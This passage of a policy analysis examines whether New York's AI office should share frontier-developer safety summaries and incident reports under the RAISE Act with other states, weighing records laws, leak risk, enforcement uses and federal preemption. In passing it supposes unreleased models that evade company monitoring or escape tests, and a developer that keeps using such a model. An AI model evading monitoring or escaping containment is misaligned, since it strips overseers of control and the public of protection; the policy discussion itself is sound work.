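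- It could require the recipient to claim every exemption that its law allows. Without such a promise, an official might release a document that they were entitled to withhold.
- It could require the recipient to report a leak immediately.

A promise to delete the reports after reading them would be riskier, because an agency that deleted a public record to keep it from journalists might break its state's rules on keeping records.

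The most useful term would require a written opinion from the other state's lawyers, identifying the exemption they would rely on and the parts of a report it would cover. DIGIT could then send full reports to states with a suitable exemption, while Florida might receive only a version without sensitive details. This would take some work, but DIGIT would need to do it only once for each state and update it when the law changed.

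FOIL also bars New York agencies from signing a contract for creating or maintaining records if the contract impairs the public's right to inspect them. A contract with CSBS could therefore protect reports that the RAISE Act exempts, but it couldn't make other DFS records secret.

If another state broke its agreement, DIGIT's main remedy would be to stop sharing with it. That might persuade an agency to be careful, but it wouldn't make a published report secret again.

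### The developers' case against sharing

Developers have a serious security objection. An honest summary might explain that a certain unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, that it once got past the company's monitoring, and that the company hasn't fully fixed the weakness. Those details may be the most useful ones to other states, but a hacker or foreign government that read them would also learn which company to attack, what it would gain by stealing the model, and perhaps how to get in. The danger is greater if companies often run more advanced models internally with fewer safeguards, which is Narayan's own starting point.

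Each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that every state has a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of the others. If DIGIT shares with five states, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If it shares with all 49 others, the chance is about 39%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the states are not equally careful.

The redaction rules make the developers' position worse. Developers may redact the documents they publish, but section 1422 gives them no matching right for confidential filings. A company might accept this when one office in New York will read the summary, but it would be less willing to if the same text could be sent to Florida and released in response to a records request. It might also have little recourse against the person who released it, because under Florida's statute an agency employee who releases a trade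 secret in good faith while doing their job is not liable.

Perhaps the best argument against sharing is that it could leave New York with less information. If developers expect fifty governments to read their summaries, their lawyers will remove everything the law doesn't clearly require. The law requires very little, so New York and the other states would all receive summaries with little in them.

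Some of these concerns have good answers. DIGIT may consider trade secrets and security before it transmits a report, and it can remove the dangerous details. Officials in another state usually need to know what a model did, whether anyone there is at risk and what they should do about it. They rarely need the technical details of how it escaped. Developers also can't make a summary as empty as they like, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. DIGIT could also try to set minimum contents by regulation.

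The objection is also much weaker for incident reports. A developer usually has to file one only after someone has died or been injured, and many people would think the public should know about such an event anyway. A company's wish to avoid embarrassment is not a security concern, and it shouldn't stop New York from warning other states.

The developers have the stronger argument about detailed summaries, at least until DIGIT has checked the recipient states' records laws. DIGIT could begin by sending full summaries only to a few states whose lawyers have identified a suitable exemption. For Florida and states like it, the safest rule would be to send only what New York would be willing to make public.

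## What other states could do with the reports, and other ways to share them

Another state has a reason to do the work of keeping a report secret only if it can use the report. It might use the report to protect its own computer systems, to question or sue the developer, or to write better laws. But the states best able to do these things, California and Illinois, already receive similar reports from developers. States that don't receive them would learn more from New York's reports, but most are less prepared to act on them.

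### Warning of a threat

State governments run hospitals, benefit systems and police databases, all of which attract hackers. Suppose DIGIT learns from an internal-use summary that a company's unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. The company may release the model within months, and rivals may soon build models that are just as capable. An official in Ohio who knew this could install security updates sooner, disconnect old systems from the internet and test the state's backups, all without needing to understand the model.

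Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates how early notice might help states. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of the model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider government reviews of the most capable models before release. If state security staff had read about Mythos while Anthropic was still using it only internally, they might have had extra weeks to prepare. But a quarterly summary could have arrived too late.

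Most incident reports will be less useful as warnings because they will follow a death or injury. They would still matter if the danger continued, for example if thieves had a model's weights and could use them against targets in other states.

### Questions and lawsuits

Every state has laws against deceptive business practices and computer hacking, and attorneys general can generally demand documents from a company before deciding whether to sue. They would learn from a shared report which company to ask and what to ask about.

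For example, a developer might promise in its published safety framework to stop using any model that evades its monitoring, while its summary shows that it kept using one. An attorney general could argue that the promise misled customers in their state. The company might reply that nobody bought its product because of a safety framework, so the case would not be easy to win. But without the summary, the attorney general would probably not know that the company had kept using the model.

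Quoting the summary in a lawsuit might make it public, so an attorney general would be safer treating the report as a lead and obtaining the company's own documents separately.

Acting early could also save evidence. As LaRoche pointed out, state AI laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident. But a company that has good reason to expect a lawsuit usually has to keep the relevant records. A letter from an attorney general could give a company that reason, but it would have to arrive before the company deleted its logs.

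A state can usually sue only if it has some connection to the conduct or the harm. If a company in California uses a risky model only on its own premises and nobody in Ohio is hurt, Ohio has little basis for a case. Its attorney general could write to the company, but the company could decline to answer.

### Evidence for new laws

Legislators who want to regulate AI have little evidence to guide them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents California's law partly as a way to produce the missing evidence. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

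On this view, New York's reports would be useful even to a state that could not yet act on them. For example, if several companies' summaries barely covered the risk that a model could evade its monitoring, a legislator in another state could draft a bill requiring companies to test for it.

Legislators can't quote a confidential summary in a public debate, so an official would have to describe the general pattern without naming companies, and opponents could fairly ask for proof. Legislators could also misread years without an incident report, which might mean that frontier models are safe or only that the threshold for reporting is very high.

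### Which states could act on a report

**California and Illinois** have the most legal power, because their laws already require frontier developers to report to them, and they are also building technical skill. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's reports. The publication concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Illinois requires independent audits of developers, according to CSIS, while New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law. Illinois could therefore check a New York summary against an auditor's findings, which New York can't do itself.

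In November 2026, New York announced a state-backed AI safety research centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). If the centre helped DIGIT explain its reports, a state without any experts could make much better use of them.

**Michigan and Massachusetts** were considering frontier AI bills as of June 2026. Until they pass one, they can act only under general laws. But they may be the most promising recipients, because their legislators are already working on the subject and receive no reports. New York's experience could also help them choose between approaches. Michigan's bill would require independent audits, while Massachusetts's would only require developers to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. If New York's summaries turned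 out to be vague, the case for Michigan's approach would be stronger.

Most other states have consumer-protection law, criminal law and a cybersecurity office, but probably nobody whose job is to assess frontier models. Their financial regulators, who would receive the reports under Narayan's proposal, have some knowledge of AI. In September 2026, CSBS published guidance with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). CSBS has also set up an AI advisory group that includes academics, financial firms and nonprofits.

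But the guidance concerns how banks use AI, and the advisory group covers AI in financial services. Knowing what to ask a bank about its software doesn't necessarily prepare an examiner to judge a developer's claim that a model's escape from a test was harmless.

Financial regulators would still be reasonable recipients for warnings about cyberattacks, though not for reports about biological weapons. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and banks are obvious targets for an AI model that is good at hacking. If DIGIT warned these regulators that such a model existed, they could tell banks to prepare.

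### The case against sharing widely

Sending a report to a state that can't act on it adds a risk of leaks and no benefit. This is a good argument against sending every detailed summary to every state, but a weaker one against sending short warnings, because almost any state can install security updates or alert its hospitals. Before sending any summaries, DIGIT could ask each state how it would use them.

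Sharing the reports is most likely to make developers less candid if the readers include dozens of attorneys general, who may sue them. No company has filed a report yet, so there is no evidence of how large this effect would be. It may be modest, because New York's attorney general can already receive the reports and sue large developers, so developers' lawyers will be cautious from the start.

DIGIT could reduce the problem by asking recipients to promise not to use summaries as evidence against the developer. This would make the summaries less useful for enforcement, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile because they depend heavily on the company's willingness to explain itself. DIGIT should not ask for the same promise for incident reports, because they describe events that have usually hurt someone.

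The third objection is that developers would face conflicting demands. In *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, Omaar complains that nearly identical state laws already impose "a compliance tax" on developers, who must make duplicate filings with different deadlines. A report to one state doesn't satisfy the other.

Sharing the reports could lead to many more questions for companies, even though it wouldn't require another filing. In the days after an incident, a company might hear from ten states, each with its own deadline, while its engineers were still trying to stop the model. One state might ask it to preserve a system unchanged and another might ask it to shut the system down. DIGIT could prevent much of this by collecting the other states' questions and sending the company a single list, although it couldn't stop an attorney general from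 acting separately.

The large developers, whose fees pay for New York's AI office, could also object that they were funding a service for other states.

However, sharing might eventually reduce duplication, because a state that could rely on copies from New York would have less reason to require its own reports. That would address part of Omaar's complaint, but the state would then depend on DIGIT, which can stop sharing at any time.

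Sending full summaries to a few states and urgent incident reports to any state in danger would meet most of these objections. This is less than the nationwide sharing in the title of Narayan's article, but the states without the summaries would miss little they could have used.

### Other ways to share

New York has several alternatives to the financial regulators' platform. The table compares them, with the platform for reference.

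| Route | Speed | Reach | Secrecy | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulators' platform | Probably months to adapt | Most states | Strong logins, but each state's records law applies | Probably not in New York |
| Direct agreements | Weeks for the first state | A few states at first | Terms can suit each state's law | Probably not in New York |
| Attorneys general | Fast for a particular case | Potentially every state | Better during an open investigation | Probably not |
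| Federal recipient | Fast to send, uncertain after that | Every state, if federal officials pass on warnings | Federal records law applies | Probably not |
| New York's annual report | Up to a year or more after an incident | Anyone | Contains no secrets | No |
| New legislation | Months or years | Depends on the law | A state can protect reports only in its own agencies | Yes |

#### Direct agreements

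DIGIT could sign an agreement with a state such as Massachusetts and send reports to named officials through an ordinary encrypted file service. CSBS would not have to change anything, and the reports would go straight to the right agency. The US Constitution restricts agreements that states make with each other without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has long applied this restriction only to agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. An agreement to share documents probably doesn't do that.

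Forty-nine direct agreements would take a small office a long time, and each would need updating. For four or five states, though, direct agreements look better than the platform in almost every respect.

#### Attorneys general

Sharing the reports with attorneys general would avoid the problem of sending AI reports to bank examiners. Every state has an attorney general, and they often investigate companies jointly. They can also demand documents and sue. Many states' public records laws protect files in open investigations from disclosure, although that protection might not cover a summary that wasn't part of an investigation.

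The Act authorizes DIGIT, not New York's attorney general, to pass reports to other governments, so it would be safer for DIGIT to send them to the other attorneys general itself. This route suits incident reports far better than routine summaries, because developers would be most guarded in the summaries if they knew that prosecutors everywhere would read each one.

#### A federal recipient

New York could instead send its reports to one federal agency, which would then warn the states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, has much more relevant expertise than most states. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the White House's AI Action Plan also calls for a centre to share information about AI threats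 across critical infrastructure, which would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A federal agency could combine New York's reports with its own test results and secret intelligence. But New York's law would not require the agency to tell the states anything, so other states would have to rely on federal goodwill. The present administration opposes much of what the states are doing on AI.

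#### New York's annual report

From January 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in the legislature, and senior members of two committees. The Act doesn't exempt this report from FOIL, so officials in any state should be able to read it.

The annual report will come too late to serve as a warning, because an incident early in one year might not appear until the next. Its anonymised totals will also reveal very little if there were only one or two incidents. If there was only one and the newspapers had covered it, removing the company's name would not hide its identity.

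The report could still be useful to legislators. The text on the New York State Senate website requires it to include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", and only information about incidents has to be anonymised and aggregated. DIGIT could therefore describe weaknesses it had seen in several companies' summaries, as long as it left out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could also recommend changes to the Act.

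### What RAISE Act 2.0 would add

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the proposed second version of the RAISE Act at the end of October 2026. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models, according to StateScoop. A spending test would include a rich company with no products and so no revenue.

The bill would affect sharing mainly by giving New York more information worth sending. Companies would have to report a significant increase in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate AI research, within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, so the report could serve as a warning. Companies would also submit quarterly reports on how much of their AI research was automated, including whether they were using models to speed up work on later ones.

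Independent examiners licensed by the state would evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. Licensed examiners could give other states more reliable information than a company's own summary.

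The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. These powers would probably make developers less frank in their reports to DIGIT, since what they disclose might lead to limits on their work.

DIGIT might have no express power to send the new reports to anyone unless legislators also extended the sharing clause. They could do this in 2027, when the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because the current legislative session ends in December.

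### How federal action could change this

The federal government is trying to limit what states may require of AI developers. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't repeal state laws. It relies instead on lawsuits and, as CSIS describes, possible limits to federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". A state that only receives reports has no AI law that the order could apply to, so New York's reports might appeal to a state that wants the information but fears losing federal money if it passes its own law.

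#### Preemption in Congress

Congress could go further, because a federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 it considered and then dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Four proposals in two years, counting that one, have differed a good deal:

- In June 2026 a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
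- In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.
- In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reported that they had not published a text.

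Preemption is the disputed part of the FRONTIER Act. ARI, an advocacy group, calls the preemption controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

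None of these proposals appears to have become law as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports and risk summaries, New York would receive no new ones, though it could presumably share those it already held. A narrower law might leave the reporting duties in place. Congress could also make sharing easier by keeping shared reports secret in every state, including Florida.

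#### A federal AI watchdog

In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent body to vet AI models, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which oversees brokerage firms. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and there has been no public decision since.

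Such a body could hire the technical experts that most states lack, and it might become the obvious place to send reports. But if the AI watchdog were set up like Finra, which is not formally part of the government, it might not be one of the "other governmental entities" that DIGIT may send reports to. DIGIT could avoid the question by sending the reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission instead.

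#### Meeting a federal standard instead

The RAISE Act already allows for federal rules by letting developers follow a designated federal incident-reporting standard and send New York copies of their reports. California and Illinois have similar clauses, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. New York's and California's clauses cover only incident reports, while Illinois's also covers safety frameworks and audits.

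A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates New York law, even if the standard is voluntary guidance at the federal level. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the Act's conditions.

The clause could also help the Act survive in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law implicitly overrides a state law because the two conflict. Morrison Foerster argues that letting companies meet the state's requirements by following the federal rule makes such a conflict less likely. The clause would not protect the Act if Congress expressly barred states from requiring reports.

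The main effect for other states is that New York would still have incident reports to share if developers moved to a federal system. Developers would also still have to send New York their internal-use summaries, because the Act doesn't allow a federal standard to replace them.
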